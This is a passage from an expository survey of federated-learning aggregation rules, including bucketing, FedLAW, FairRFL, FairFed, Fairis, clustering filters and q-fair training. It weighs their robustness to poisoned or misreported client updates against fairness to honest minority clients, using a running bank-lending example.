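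For example, if each of 100 clients holds two of the ten digits, about 20 of them hold sevens. Suppose that for some parameter useful for recognising a seven, those 20 clients send 1 and the other 80 send 0. The average is 0.2, so the model learns something about sevens. The median is 0, and it stays at 0 however many rounds the server runs. A trimmed mean that drops 20% of the values from each end is also 0. The farm workers' bank is in the same position as the clients with sevens. How often this leads to false rejection is an empirical question.

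Differences between honest clients also make attacks harder to detect. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, describe an attack called Little Is Enough, which fits its distortion to the spread of the honest updates. The more those updates vary, the larger the distortion can be.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed *bucketing*, a simple way to reduce both problems. The server randomly sorts the clients into small groups, averages the updates within each group, and applies the robust rule to the group averages, which are more alike than the individual updates. If the 100 clients in the earlier example are split into groups of five, about 32% of the groups will contain no client with sevens, and about 42% will contain exactly one and so average 0.2. The median of the group averages will almost always be 0.2, the same as the plain average,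 so the model can learn to recognise a seven.

Bucketing reduces the number of bad clients the median can tolerate, because one bad client can spoil the average of its whole group. The median of 100 separate updates can withstand 49 bad clients. With 20 groups of five, ten bad clients in ten different groups can spoil half of the averages. Smaller groups lower this risk but also mix the clients less. Even with pairs, if 40% of the clients are bad, about 64% of the groups will contain at least one. Bucketing therefore suits a federation with many kinds of honest client and few bad ones.

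Random groups can also turn out lopsided. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) mixes clients deliberately. The server uses each client's first update to estimate what kind of data it holds, then builds groups that contain as many kinds as possible. It trains a separate model for each group, and the models vote on every prediction. Each malicious client belongs to one group and can at worst turn one correct vote into a wrong one, which cuts the correct answer's lead by two. If 12 of 15 groups are right and the other three agree on a wrong answer, the lead is nine, and four malicious clients cannot overturn it. Deliberate mixing tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping. Unlike bucketing, CARVY-FL never merges the groups into one model, but the result supports the idea that mixing different clients makes a majority more reliable.

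### Learning the weights

Most robust rules give equal weight to every client that passes the test. FedLAW, which Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, instead learns the weights along with the model. It looks for the model $\theta$ and the client weights $a_i$ that together minimise the weighted loss:

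$$\min_{\theta,\,a}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i f_i(\theta)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i a_i=1,\;\; 0\le a_i\le t,\;\; \text{at most } s \text{ weights above } 0$$

Here $f_i$ is client $i$'s loss. The cap $t$ prevents the server from relying on a few clients, and the limit $s$ forces it to drop some. If the server expects $f$ bad clients and sets $s=m-f$ and $t=1/(m-f)$, the method must drop exactly $f$ clients and treat the rest equally, as older rules do. A higher cap lets the weights vary. Each round then has five steps:

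1. The server sends out the model, and each client returns its gradient $g_i$, the direction in which its loss rises fastest.
2. The server takes a trial step using the current weights and sends out the trial model.
3. Each client returns its loss and its gradient on the trial model.
4. The server gives each client a new score, $h_i=a_i+\alpha\beta\,(g_i\cdot\tilde g)-\beta f_i$, where $\tilde g$ is the weighted average of the trial gradients, $f_i$ is the loss just reported, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. It keeps the $s$ highest scores and adjusts them to meet the constraints.
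5. The server takes the real step with the new weights.

FedLAW gives a client more weight if its gradient points the same way as the others' and less if the trial model fits its data badly. Parsa and colleagues tested it on 200 clients with uneven data, up to 40% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, with 40% of the clients flipping labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the next best rule. When the attackers reversed their gradients and the data were more uneven still, its lead narrowed to 59.4% against 56.2%. In the same tests, clipping broke down under some attacks, with or without bucketing, and the geometric median lost more than 31% of its accuracy in one comparison as the data became more uneven.

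FedLAW's theorem limits how far the combined gradient can be from the honest average, provided that $m\ge 2f+2$ and no malicious gradient is longer than the longest honest one, which the server can enforce by clipping. But the bound grows with the differences between honest clients. With 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, the terms that depend only on the spread of the honest gradients add up to more than 32 times that spread. The theorem guarantees a roughly correct direction only if the whole bound is smaller than the length of the honest average gradient, which requires a spread under about 3% of that length. The most uneven test, in which most clients' data came largely from one category, seems unlikely to have met that condition, so the experiments are better evidence for FedLAW than the theorem is.

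FedLAW also gives up part of the original appeal, because clients must respond twice per round and report their losses. Parsa and colleagues argue that flexible weights help representation, since the server can compensate for categories that became scarce when it dropped bad clients. But the scoring formula also works against representation, because it gives lower scores to clients with high losses, which q-FFL favours. The farm workers' bank would score lower for both its high loss and its unusual gradient. The reported results are average accuracies, so they don't show which effect is stronger for such a client.

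### Repairing an update instead of dropping it

Some outlying updates contain useful information in exaggerated form. *FairRFL* (Augello, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies *selfish* clients, which inflate their updates to make the global model fit their own data. A hospital with rare cases might do this. Discarding its update would leave the model weak on those cases, and including the update as sent would harm the other clients.

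FairRFL first measures the length of every update. It flags a client if its length exceeds the median length by more than 2.5 times the scaled MAD. It then mixes the flagged update $\hat u_s$ with the coordinate-wise median update $u_{\mathrm{med}}$,

$$u'_s=\beta\,\hat u_s+(1-\beta)\,u_{\mathrm{med}}$$

and chooses $\beta$ so that the result has the median length. This does more than clipping, because it also pulls the update's direction back towards the other clients.

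In a worked example from the paper, five clients train a model with two parameters. Four send honest updates of length 1.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.2. The fifth has a true update of (0.40, 0.90) but sends (1.39, 1.47), with a length of 2.02. The cut-off is about 1.75, so the server flags only the fifth client. With $\beta=0.45$ the repaired update is (0.52, 0.96), close to the true one. The server's options compare as follows:

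| Treatment of the fifth client | Combined update | Distance from the honest result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest update | (−0.13, 0.60) | 0 |
| Inflated update, included as sent | (0.07, 0.71) | 0.23 |
| Inflated update, dropped | (−0.26, 0.52) | 0.15 |
| Inflated update, repaired | (−0.11, 0.61) | 0.03 |

Augello and colleagues ran larger tests with 50 clients, each holding two categories of data, on CIFAR-10 and on recognising physical activities from sensor readings. Without a defence, one selfish client could raise the model's accuracy on its own data by up to 39% and more than quadruple the variance of accuracy between clients. When several clients were selfish, they worked against each other and left everybody worse off, with accuracy as low as 18.9% in one case. FairRFL's test caught all the selfish clients but also raised some false alarms, and its repair kept accuracy steady however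 strongly the selfish clients inflated their updates. The plain median did poorly even with no selfish clients, which is consistent with the ARFED results on uneven data.

Repair alone did not equalize accuracy across clients. To address this, FairRFL adds a version of q-FFL in which each client adjusts the parameter $q$ using its own loss and the median loss. This addition changes what clients do and relies on the losses they report.

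A false alarm harms an honest client less under FairRFL than under a filter, because the server pulls the update towards the median and still uses it, but the harm can still be large. The repair recovers the true update only if the median is close to the honest average and the client's true update is of roughly median length. Augello and colleagues prove that an effective selfish update must be longer than the client's true one, but note that a long update need not be selfish. The farm workers' bank might send a long update because the current model fits its customers badly.

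FairRFL is also poorly suited to ordinary prejudice. A bank that has prejudiced records but follows the protocol doesn't inflate anything, and if its update is of normal length, FairRFL will include it unchanged. Augello and colleagues measure fairness between clients, and the ARFED and FedLAW experiments measure accuracy on images, so none of these results shows whether the gap between men and women would narrow.

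## The case for weighting clients by the unfairness they report

None of the rules in the previous section measures how a model treats men and women. *Fairis* argues for weighting clients by fairness instead, because distance-based rules can miss fairness poisoning.

Clients can measure unfairness themselves. A bank has the loan records, the outcomes and, if it collects them, the applicants' sex or race. It can compute an EOD on its own data and send that one number with its update, so the server needs no test data. The server also has no reason to penalise the farm workers' bank for sending an unusual update, since a model can treat men and women alike even when its update is far from the rest.

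### FairFed: staying close to the global score

Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, start from FedAvg's weights and adjust them every round. Each client $k$ measures the EOD of the current global model on its own records, $E_k$. The clients also combine their counts to obtain the EOD over everybody's records, $E$. The distance between the two is the client's gap, $\Delta_k=|E-E_k|$, and the client's weight $a_k$ changes by

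$$a_k^{t}=a_k^{t-1}-\beta\Big(\Delta_k-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\Delta_i\Big)$$

where $m$ is the number of clients. A client with a larger gap than average loses weight, and one with a smaller gap gains it. Subtracting the average keeps the total unchanged. The constant $\beta$ sets how fast the weights move, and at $\beta=0$ they stay at FedAvg's values. A client with records from only one group has no EOD, so the rule uses the difference between its accuracy and the average accuracy instead.

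FairFed also works when the server can't see individual updates. Each client computes its own weight and multiplies its update by that weight, and secure aggregation gives the server only the sums.

The rule rewards agreement with the global score even when that score is bad. If three equal clients score 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10 and the global score is 0.30, the fairest client has the largest gap and loses weight. Ezzeldin and colleagues designed the rule to accompany *local debiasing*, in which each client corrects its own training, for example by reweighting its records as Chang and Shokri's clients did. A client that measures the same unfairness as the whole federation will correct it in the right direction, whereas a client that measures a different pattern may correct the wrong thing.

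The rule depends heavily on local debiasing. On Adult, a standard set of census records for predicting income, FairFed needed at least 40% of the clients to debias their data before it beat ordinary averaging with local debiasing. When all five clients did so and their shares of men and women differed sharply, the EOD went from −0.174 under FedAvg to −0.065 with local debiasing, and to −0.017 with both local debiasing and FairFed. The sign is negative because the model identified a smaller share of the high-earning women than of the high-earning men. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. When the clients' data were alike, FairFed added almost nothing. The gain was also modest on census records split into the fifty states and Puerto Rico, where the gap by race went from −0.062 under FedAvg to −0.050.

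### Fairis: the client's own score

Fairis, from August 2026, drops the comparison with the global score. Each client measures the absolute EOD of its own locally trained model, and the server sets

$$a_k=\frac{\eta-E_k}{\sum_j(\eta-E_j)},\qquad \eta>1$$

Take three clients of equal size that report 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18, with $\eta=1.01$. The numerators are 0.16, 0.79 and 0.83, which add up to 1.78. Dividing by this total gives weights of about 0.09, 0.44 and 0.47. The FairFed column below uses the same scores, a global score of 0.42 and $\beta=1$:

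| | Reported EOD | FedAvg | FairFed, after one round | Fairis, η = 1.01 | Fairis, η = 1.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Client B | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Client C | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

If the scores stayed the same, FairFed would cut Client A's weight to 0.05 in the second round and below zero in the third, when the usual implementation sets it to zero. Fairis always gives every client some weight, because an EOD can't exceed 1 and $\eta$ is above 1, so every numerator is at least $\eta-1$. This matters because a biased client may hold most of the records of the group that suffers from the bias, and excluding it would remove that group from the model.

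The guarantee is weak in practice. With three clients and $\eta=1.01$, a client's weight can fall to 0.005, and the researchers concede that such a client contributes little to any single round. Raising $\eta$ protects biased clients better but penalises bias less, and the weights approach equality as $\eta$ grows. Fairis ignores how many records a client has, but a second version multiplies each numerator by the client's record count.

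*Fairis* proves that a client's weight always falls as its score rises, if the other scores stay fixed. This is because a higher score shrinks the client's own numerator in the formula and leaves the others' unchanged. The same holds for the combined weight of a colluding minority. One of the researchers checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, but the theorems assume that clients report honestly, so the proofs don't show whether they will.

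### Two ways for an attacker to regain influence

An attacker can exploit FairFed's use of a global score. A malicious client can train its model until its own score equals the last global score. The gap between the two scores is then zero, so the client gains weight every round while its model stays unfair. *Fairis* gives an example with three equal clients, in which the two honest ones score 0.10 and 0.85. The attacker's share of the weight reaches 55% in the first round and 100% in the fourth. Under Fairis, the same client would gain nothing by matching another score, since only a client that scores zero gets full weight.

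The attack achieved little on real data. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, the attacker matched the global score almost exactly, but its weight rose only from 0.342 to 0.349. It also had to give up most of its bias, ending with an EOD of 0.145, compared with 0.696 for an attacker that only maximised unfairness. The global score depends on the honest clients, so an attacker that matches it can be only about as unfair as they are. On two larger datasets, the attacker did not match the score within 16 rounds.

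The attack also depends on every client scoring its own model. In the version Ezzeldin and colleagues describe, clients score the shared model, so an attacker's training affects its score only indirectly. To match the global score reliably, the attacker would have to choose its records carefully or report a false score.

The other route to influence works against any weighting rule. A client moves the model by its weight times its update, so it can make up for a small weight with a long update. If Client A, with a weight of 0.09, makes its update 3.7 times as long, it moves the model as far as it would have with an equal third of the weight. Fairis therefore clips every update to a maximum length $C$, which limits a client's effect to

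$$\|a_k u_k\|\le a_k C$$

Without clipping there is no limit. The researchers set $C$ from the lengths of honest updates in a trial run with no attackers, which may not be possible in a real deployment. Clipping also shortened between 9% and 31% of the honest updates.

### Less weight for the attacker, but not always fairer models

The main security test used German Credit, Taiwan Credit (30,000 credit-card customers) and Adult (about 30,000 people). One of three clients trained its model to widen the difference between its predictions for the two groups. The clients shared only the first two layers of a small neural network and kept the rest private. In each cell below, the first number is the attacker's weight and the second is the honest clients' average EOD, on test records that no client had trained on:

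| Rule | German Credit | Taiwan Credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.395 / 0.378 | 0.210 / 0.485 | 0.303 / 0.519 |
| Equal weights | 0.333 / 0.420 | 0.333 / 0.542 | 0.333 / 0.479 |
| FairFed, β = 1 | 0.380 / 0.356 | 0.000 / 0.466 | 0.180 / 0.499 |
| Fairis, η = 1.01 | 0.005 / 0.386 | 0.048 / 0.409 | 0.183 / 0.510 |
| Fairis, η = 1.32 | 0.108 / 0.383 | 0.154 / 0.500 | 0.230 / 0.519 |
| Fairis with record counts, η = 1.01 | 0.007 / 0.384 | 0.007 / 0.382 | 0.185 / 0.525 |

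Fairis reduced the attacker's weight on all three datasets, but the honest clients' models became clearly fairer than under FedAvg only on Taiwan Credit. On German Credit, the attacker's weight fell from 40% to 0.5%, but the honest clients' models were no fairer.

The German figure of 0.005 is the lowest weight that the formula allows for one client in three, so the attacker must have reported an EOD close to 1 and the honest clients an EOD close to 0. Yet the honest clients' models had an EOD of almost 0.39 on the test records. This is probably because models trained on few records fit them almost perfectly, and a model that makes no errors on its training data shows no gap there. A score measured on training records can therefore miss serious unfairness.

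The attackers in the table were also fairly easy to spot, since they lost between 11 and 20 percentage points of accuracy under Fairis at $\eta=1.01$. A better test is a milder attack on Taiwan Credit that lowered accuracy by about half a point. Fairis gave that attacker a weight of 0.198, which is 41% below an equal share. On Adult, mild attackers received slightly more than an equal share, because the honest clients were already unfair.

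### Ordinary runs without an attacker

The researchers also split the three datasets unevenly among honest clients. With ten clients, only the first two layers were shared; with five, the whole model was. The figures are average EODs, with $\beta=1$ and $\eta=1.01$:

| Dataset and clients | Training alone | FedAvg | Equal weights | FairFed | Fairis | Fairis with record counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
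| German, 10 | 0.230 | 0.144 | 0.112 | 0.144 | 0.112 | 0.144 |
| Taiwan, 10 | 0.401 | 0.426 | 0.445 | 0.382 | 0.467 | 0.449 |
| Adult, 10 | 0.303 | 0.209 | 0.258 | 0.173 | 0.251 | 0.202 |
| German, 5 | 0.272 | 0.098 | 0.252 | 0.098 | 0.252 | 0.098 |
| Taiwan, 5 | 0.373 | 0.161 | 0.304 | 0.190 | 0.231 | 0.087 |
| Adult, 5 | 0.342 | 0.209 | 0.194 | 0.150 | 0.184 | 0.221 |

FairFed did best most often, but no rule did best in every test. The results come from only three random splits and vary so much that many of the differences could be chance. Basic Fairis came first only on German Credit with ten clients, where it tied exactly with weighting all clients equally. Every client there had reported a fairness score of zero, so the improvement over FedAvg came from ignoring the clients' sizes rather than from the scores.

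*Fairis* says the most important experiment it lacks is a direct comparison with FairTrade, a method that looks for good compromises between accuracy and fairness. In an experiment by Kasyap and colleagues with one malicious client, disparity on the Adult dataset reached 0.442 under FairFed but only 0.049 under FairTrade.

### Clients that misreport

Fairis assumes that an attacker will corrupt its model but truthfully report how unfair the model is. An attacker has no obvious reason to do so. If Client A reported 0 instead of 0.85, its weight would rise from 0.09 to 0.38, the largest of the three. A bank that is prejudiced but not an attacker also has a motive to lie, since a high score could serve as evidence of discrimination and Fairis sends the scores to the server unencrypted.

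Other weighting rules also rely on what clients report. FedAvg uses record counts, and *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) points out that clients can inflate them. FedLAW uses reported losses, which clients can understate. Parsa and colleagues tested this with 200 clients learning to read handwritten digits, 40% of which reversed their gradients and reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average. Small understatements helped these clients for a while, but FedLAW also checks whether gradients agree, and it eventually cut their weights to zero. Fairis has no second check of this kind.

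*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) proposes tracking how each client's reported loss changes over time. In its experiment, a client's reports began to jump once it started manipulating them. This might catch a bank that suddenly claims to be fair, but a bank that had understated its EOD from the first round would show no sudden change.

A client can also report a misleading score without lying. Suppose that, as in the first section's example, 60 men and 40 women would repay, but a bank's prejudiced records mark only 20 of the women as good risks. Its model approves 54 of the 60 men and 18 of those 20 women, and rejects the other 20 women. Measured against the bank's records, the true positive rate is 0.90 for both sexes, so the EOD is zero and Fairis would give the bank the highest possible fairness score. But the model approves only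 18 of the 40 women who would repay, so their actual true positive rate is 0.45 and the actual EOD is 0.45.

### What a proof would have to cover

An electronic signature shows who sent a score but not whether it is right. A *zero-knowledge proof* can do more: it lets a client convince the server that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. For an EOD, the proof would have to establish that

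- the client scored the same model that it sent (or, under FairFed, the current global model);
- it ran that model correctly on every record;
- it counted each group's true positives correctly;
- the records are real and complete, with the right outcomes and groups.

The last point is the hardest because it concerns the world outside the computation. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes how a company under audit could build an "easy" dataset on which its model looks fair, or show the auditor one model and use another. The system prevents both by testing the decisions that real customers received, with each customer supplying a cryptographic seal on their own query. A federation of banks could copy this only if loan applicants took part, and even then the seals would not show which applicants would have repaid.

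Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. *OATH* takes just under ten seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million parameters. *FairZK* (2025) proves the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It computes a bound from the parameters and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on a specific dataset, but someone still has to supply that summary honestly.

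Clients in existing federated systems prove much less than the list requires. In *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), clients prove that their loss is below a threshold, and each proof takes under half a second. But the prototype checks only the comparison with the threshold, not the calculation of the loss, so a client could enter a false loss and prove that it is below the threshold. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), clients prove how similar their model is to a benchmark model. This is easy to prove because it involves no records, but it again measures distance rather than fairness.

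*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) has clients encrypt the number of approvals and rejections in each group. The server adds up the encrypted counts to find the parity gap of the whole federation. To catch false counts, each client proves that its numbers lie between zero and its total number of records. This doesn't catch false counts within that range, so a bank with 100 records that approved 10 women can still claim to have approved 30.

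### Fair at every bank and unfair overall

Even perfectly honest scores can mislead. Like local parity gaps, local EODs of zero can hide a large global gap. Suppose that, among applicants who would repay, Bank A rejects everyone and Bank B approves everyone:

| | Women | Women approved | Men | Men approved | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank B | 1 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
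| Both | 100 | 1 | 100 | 99 | 0.98 |

Both banks report perfect fairness, so Fairis gives them equal weight. *Fairis* acknowledges the problem and says that FairFed can't detect it either. That is true if the server averages the local scores. Ezzeldin and colleagues' version of FairFed pools the counts instead, so it would find the global gap of 0.98. But both banks would be equally far from the global score, so neither weight would change.

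The reverse can happen too, as at Makhija and colleagues' two hospitals, whose opposite age biases cancel out. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, measure unfairness by how much a decision $\hat Y$ reveals about a person's group $Z$, written $I(Z;\hat Y)$, and split it into parts:

$$I(Z;\hat Y)=\text{unique}+\text{redundant},\qquad I(Z;\hat Y\mid \text{client})=\text{unique}+\text{masked}$$

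The left-hand equation describes the whole federation, and the right-hand one describes individual clients. Unique disparity appears in both, as when a model favours men at every client. Redundant disparity arises when one group is concentrated at clients where the model approves few people, as at Bank A, and it cannot be seen in any local score. Masked disparity appears in local scores but cancels out across the federation.

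*Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* gives an upper limit on global unfairness that shows how far local scores can be trusted. The limit depends on how much the ratio of women to men among people who would repay differs between each client and the whole federation. If no client's ratio differs from the overall one by more than 5%, and no local EOD exceeds 0.10, the global EOD can't exceed 0.15. Bank A's ratio is 99 times the overall one, which makes the limit too high to be useful.

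The same paper proposes FedGFT, which uses pooled counts to change how clients train without changing their weights. It splits the global gap into one contribution per client. A client's contribution is the number of women it correctly approves divided by the number of women in the whole federation who would repay, minus the same ratio for men. Bank A contributes 0 and Bank B contributes 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98. Each client then trains to reduce the global gap as well as its own prediction errors. Bank A, which had looked perfectly fair, now has a reason to approve more of its 99 creditworthy women.

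## The case for keeping outlying clients

Robust rules and *Fairis* both reduce a suspect client's influence. Some researchers argue that the server should often increase that influence instead, because an unusual update may contain information the global model lacks. For instance, the farm workers' bank may be the only client with records of seasonal workers.

According to *RAB²-DEF* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera, 2024), filtering out clients with skewed data makes the global model perform worse on new kinds of data and denies those clients the benefit of a shared model. The paper's defence compares explanations instead of updates. The server runs every client's model on a small test set, estimates how much each input contributed to each prediction, and discards the clients whose explanations differ most from the rest. This may not help the farm workers' bank, because its model would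 rely less on time in the job than the others do, which would make its explanations unusual too.

### Discarding only isolated updates

A more modest proposal is to discard an update only if it resembles no other. An attacker acting alone will usually send an isolated update, while honest clients from the same minority tend to send similar ones.

Suppose 20 banks each send an update to the weight that a shared model gives to time in the job. Sixteen ordinary banks send values between 0.04 and 0.08, three banks that serve farm workers send −0.28, −0.30 and −0.31, and one bank sends 0.90. A quartile filter that measures distance from the average rejects the last four updates. Three clustering methods are designed to reject only the 0.90.

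*DBSCAN* (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) needs a radius and a minimum count. An update is a core point if at least the minimum number of updates, including itself, lie within the radius. An update that is neither a core point nor within the radius of one is noise, and the server discards it. With a radius of 0.05 and a minimum count of 3, the three farm workers' banks are core points and only the 0.90 is noise. With a minimum count of 5, the server would discard the farm workers' banks too.

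A *Gaussian mixture model* describes the updates as a blend of $K$ bell curves, each with its own weight $\pi_j$, centre $\mu_j$ and spread $\Sigma_j$:

$$p(u)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(u;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)$$

The server fits the curves by *expectation-maximization*. It estimates how likely each update is to belong to each curve, refits the curves using those estimates, and repeats. It then discards any update for which $\log p(u)$ is below a threshold $\tau$. With two curves, one can fit the ordinary banks and the other the farm workers' banks, leaving 0.90 improbable under both. But with three curves, the third may fit the 0.90 itself, so that it no longer looks like an outlier. The threshold is also hard to choose, because the scale of $\log p(u)$ depends on how many parameters the model has. One published test used three curves and a threshold of −20,000, values that would be of little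 use for a different model.

*Microaggregation* groups clients by attributes such as sex, age or ethnicity before checking their updates for outliers. Clients that consider themselves part of a minority declare these attributes to the other clients. The grouping algorithm finds the client whose attributes are farthest from the average, then the client farthest from that one. It puts each of the two in a cluster with its $k-1$ nearest neighbours, removes both clusters, and repeats with the remaining clients. Every cluster has between $k$ and $2k-1$ members. Each cluster trains its own model and discards updates that are outliers within the cluster, and the server averages the cluster models in proportion to their size.

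In tests on census, sports and marketing records, all three methods rejected honest minority clients less often than a distance filter did, and microaggregation did best. But about a third of the clients in those tests held minority records, which made their cluster easy to find. If only one bank served farm workers, its update would still be isolated, and DBSCAN would label it as noise.

### Colluders and prejudiced banks form clusters too

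The main objection to these methods is that attackers can work together. If three attackers all send 0.90, they form a tighter cluster than the farm workers' banks, and DBSCAN keeps them. One person may also be able to register several fake clients, which is far easier with phones than with banks. The tests included only one attacker among 50 or 90 clients, so they did not measure how the methods handle collusion.

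The same weakness applies to unintended bias. If several banks once followed the same lending manual and refused loans to the same kinds of women, their updates will probably be alike. A clustering method would then treat these banks as a legitimate minority and keep their updates, even though clients' updates may be similar because of a shared prejudice rather than similar customers.

Microaggregation narrows the search for outliers to clients with similar attributes, but it requires people to reveal their ethnicity or sexual orientation to strangers, in a system meant to keep data private. Attackers can also lie about their attributes to enter a minority's cluster. A large $k$ would make it harder for them to take over a cluster, but the tests gave the best accuracy at $k=3$. If the server applies the quartile filter within a cluster of three, it can never reject a client, because the largest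 of three distances always falls within the limits. The method also suits phones better than banks, since a bank has customers of every sex and age and no such attributes of its own to declare.

All three methods also require the server to see individual updates, so ordinary secure aggregation rules them out.

### Training for the worst-served client

Keeping the farm workers' banks gives them only three of 19 equal votes, so the global model will still mostly follow the ordinary banks. Fair optimization methods go further by giving more weight to clients the model serves badly.

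Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, begin by asking whom the model is for. FedAvg fits the mixture of data that happens to arrive, which depends on accidents such as whose phone is charging and connected. They imagine a service that trains mostly on expensive phones, whose owners are largely software engineers and other technical people, although most of the people who will use the model are not. Since nobody knows the right mixture in advance, they train for the worst one:

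$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\;\sum_k \lambda_k F_k(\theta)$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the share of client $k$ in the mixture, and $\Lambda$ is the set of mixtures to guard against. If $\Lambda$ contains every possible mixture, the worst one puts all its weight on the client with the highest loss, because an average can't exceed its largest member. Training then minimizes the highest client loss.

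The proof that this can help uses a simple example, restated here with two banks that hold the same number of records. Every applicant at Bank 1 repays, and half of those at Bank 2 do. All applicants at both banks have identical features, so the model must assign them the same probability of repayment. Its loss on each applicant is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome.

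| | Predicted chance of repayment | Loss at Bank 1 | Loss at Bank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75% | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Agnostic training | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Agnostic training lowers the worst loss by 0.14, a gap that ordinary training could not close even with more data. But it also more than doubles Bank 1's loss and produces a model no better than a coin toss. This may be a fair compromise if Bank 2's customers really are that unpredictable, but not if Bank 2 filled in the outcomes at random, because then its bad records have ruined the model for everyone.

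Agnostic training also works poorly with many small clients. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the method's theoretical guarantee depends on the client with the fewest records, so the guarantee is loose for phones that hold a few hundred records each. When there are many clients, Mohri and colleagues recommend treating clusters of clients as the units, which again requires deciding how to cluster them.

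### Weighting by loss

The q-fair objective introduced in the first section is a more gradual version of the same idea. Its effect is easiest to see in the gradient of one client's term:

$$\nabla\!\left(\frac{p_k}{q+1}F_k^{\,q+1}\right)=p_k\,F_k^{\,q}\,\nabla F_k$$

Each client's gradient is the one from ordinary training multiplied by that client's loss to the power $q$. As $q$ grows, the objective approaches the agnostic one.

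Suppose an ordinary bank has a loss of 0.36 and the farm workers' bank has a loss of 0.72. They hold equally many records. The ordinary bank's data would raise the weight on time in the job by 0.10, and the farm workers' data would lower it by 0.10. The table gives the farm workers' bank's share of the total weight and the resulting change. The last column replaces it with a client whose applicants are just like the ordinary bank's but whose outcomes are all recorded the wrong way round:

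| q | Farm workers' bank's share | Change in the parameter | Share of a client with wrong labels instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | −0.033 | 77% |
| 2 | 80% | −0.060 | 92% |

The client with wrong labels gains even more weight than the farm workers' bank. A loss of 0.36 means the model gives about 70% probability to each recorded outcome. Flipping the outcomes lowers that probability to about 30% and raises the loss to 1.20. The server can't determine from the loss alone whether the model is wrong about the client's customers or the client's records are wrong.

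Records that reflect prejudice cause the same problem. Suppose the global model treats women fairly, but one bank's records label creditworthy women as bad risks. The model's predictions will not match those labels, so the bank's loss will be high and q-fair training will give the bank more weight. As the model becomes fairer, that weight will grow, and the bank's updates will push the model harder toward the prejudiced labels.

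Li and colleagues proposed q-FedAvg to train the model. Each client trains locally as usual and multiplies its update by $F_k^{\,q}$. It also sends a number that reflects how steep its part of the objective is, and the server divides the sum of the updates by the sum of these numbers. This division keeps the steps from overshooting when $q$ is large and lets the server tune the step size once, at $q=0$, and reuse it for every other $q$.

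When all the labels are right, the method helps the worst-served clients considerably. The accuracies below compare ordinary training with the value of $q$ chosen for each dataset:

| Dataset | q | Average | Worst 10% of clients | Best 10% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 1 | 80.8% → 79.0% | 18.8% → 31.1% | 100% → 100% |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3% → 87.7% | 43.0% → 69.9% | 95.7% → 94.0% |
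| Tweets | 1 | 65.1% → 66.5% | 15.9% → 23.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1% → 52.1% | 39.7% → 42.1% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

The best value of $q$ ranges from 0.001 to 5, and a server without test data can't easily find it. Li and colleagues suggest training several models with different values and letting each device choose a model using its own validation data.

They also compared q-fair and agnostic training on the two small datasets that Mohri and colleagues had used. One was the Adult census data, split into one client for people with doctorates and one for people without. Accuracy for those with doctorates was 69.9% under ordinary training, 73.0% under agnostic training and 74.4% under q-fair training with the larger of two values of $q$. Average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The worst-served client held the records of people with doctorates, who are hardly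 a disadvantaged group. These methods help the people the model predicts badly, who may not be the people a bank has treated unfairly.

### Favouring distant clients, or ignoring them

Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang (2025), in *FedTilt*, make the conflict between helping unusual clients and resisting bad ones into a setting that the server can adjust. Their global model $w$ minimizes a "tilted" average of its distances from the clients' models $w_n$:

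$$\frac{1}{q}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\,q\,\mathrm{dist}(w_n,\,w)}\right)$$

This $q$ differs from the one in q-fair learning because it acts on distance rather than loss. With squared distances, the formula gives the ordinary average at $q=0$. A positive $q$ gives distant clients more weight, and a negative $q$ can give them little or none.

In the earlier example of five banks, two of them biased, the weights on an applicant's sex ranged from 0 to 0.9 and averaged 0.37. With a very large positive $q$, the combined weight is 0.45, halfway between the extremes, so the biased banks have more influence than under FedAvg.

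Within each client, FedTilt can favour the class of records that the model predicts worst while ignoring the worst-fitting records in each class. Zhang and colleagues rate this combination high on both fairness and robustness but conclude that no setting achieves the best of both.

### Filtering updates by length

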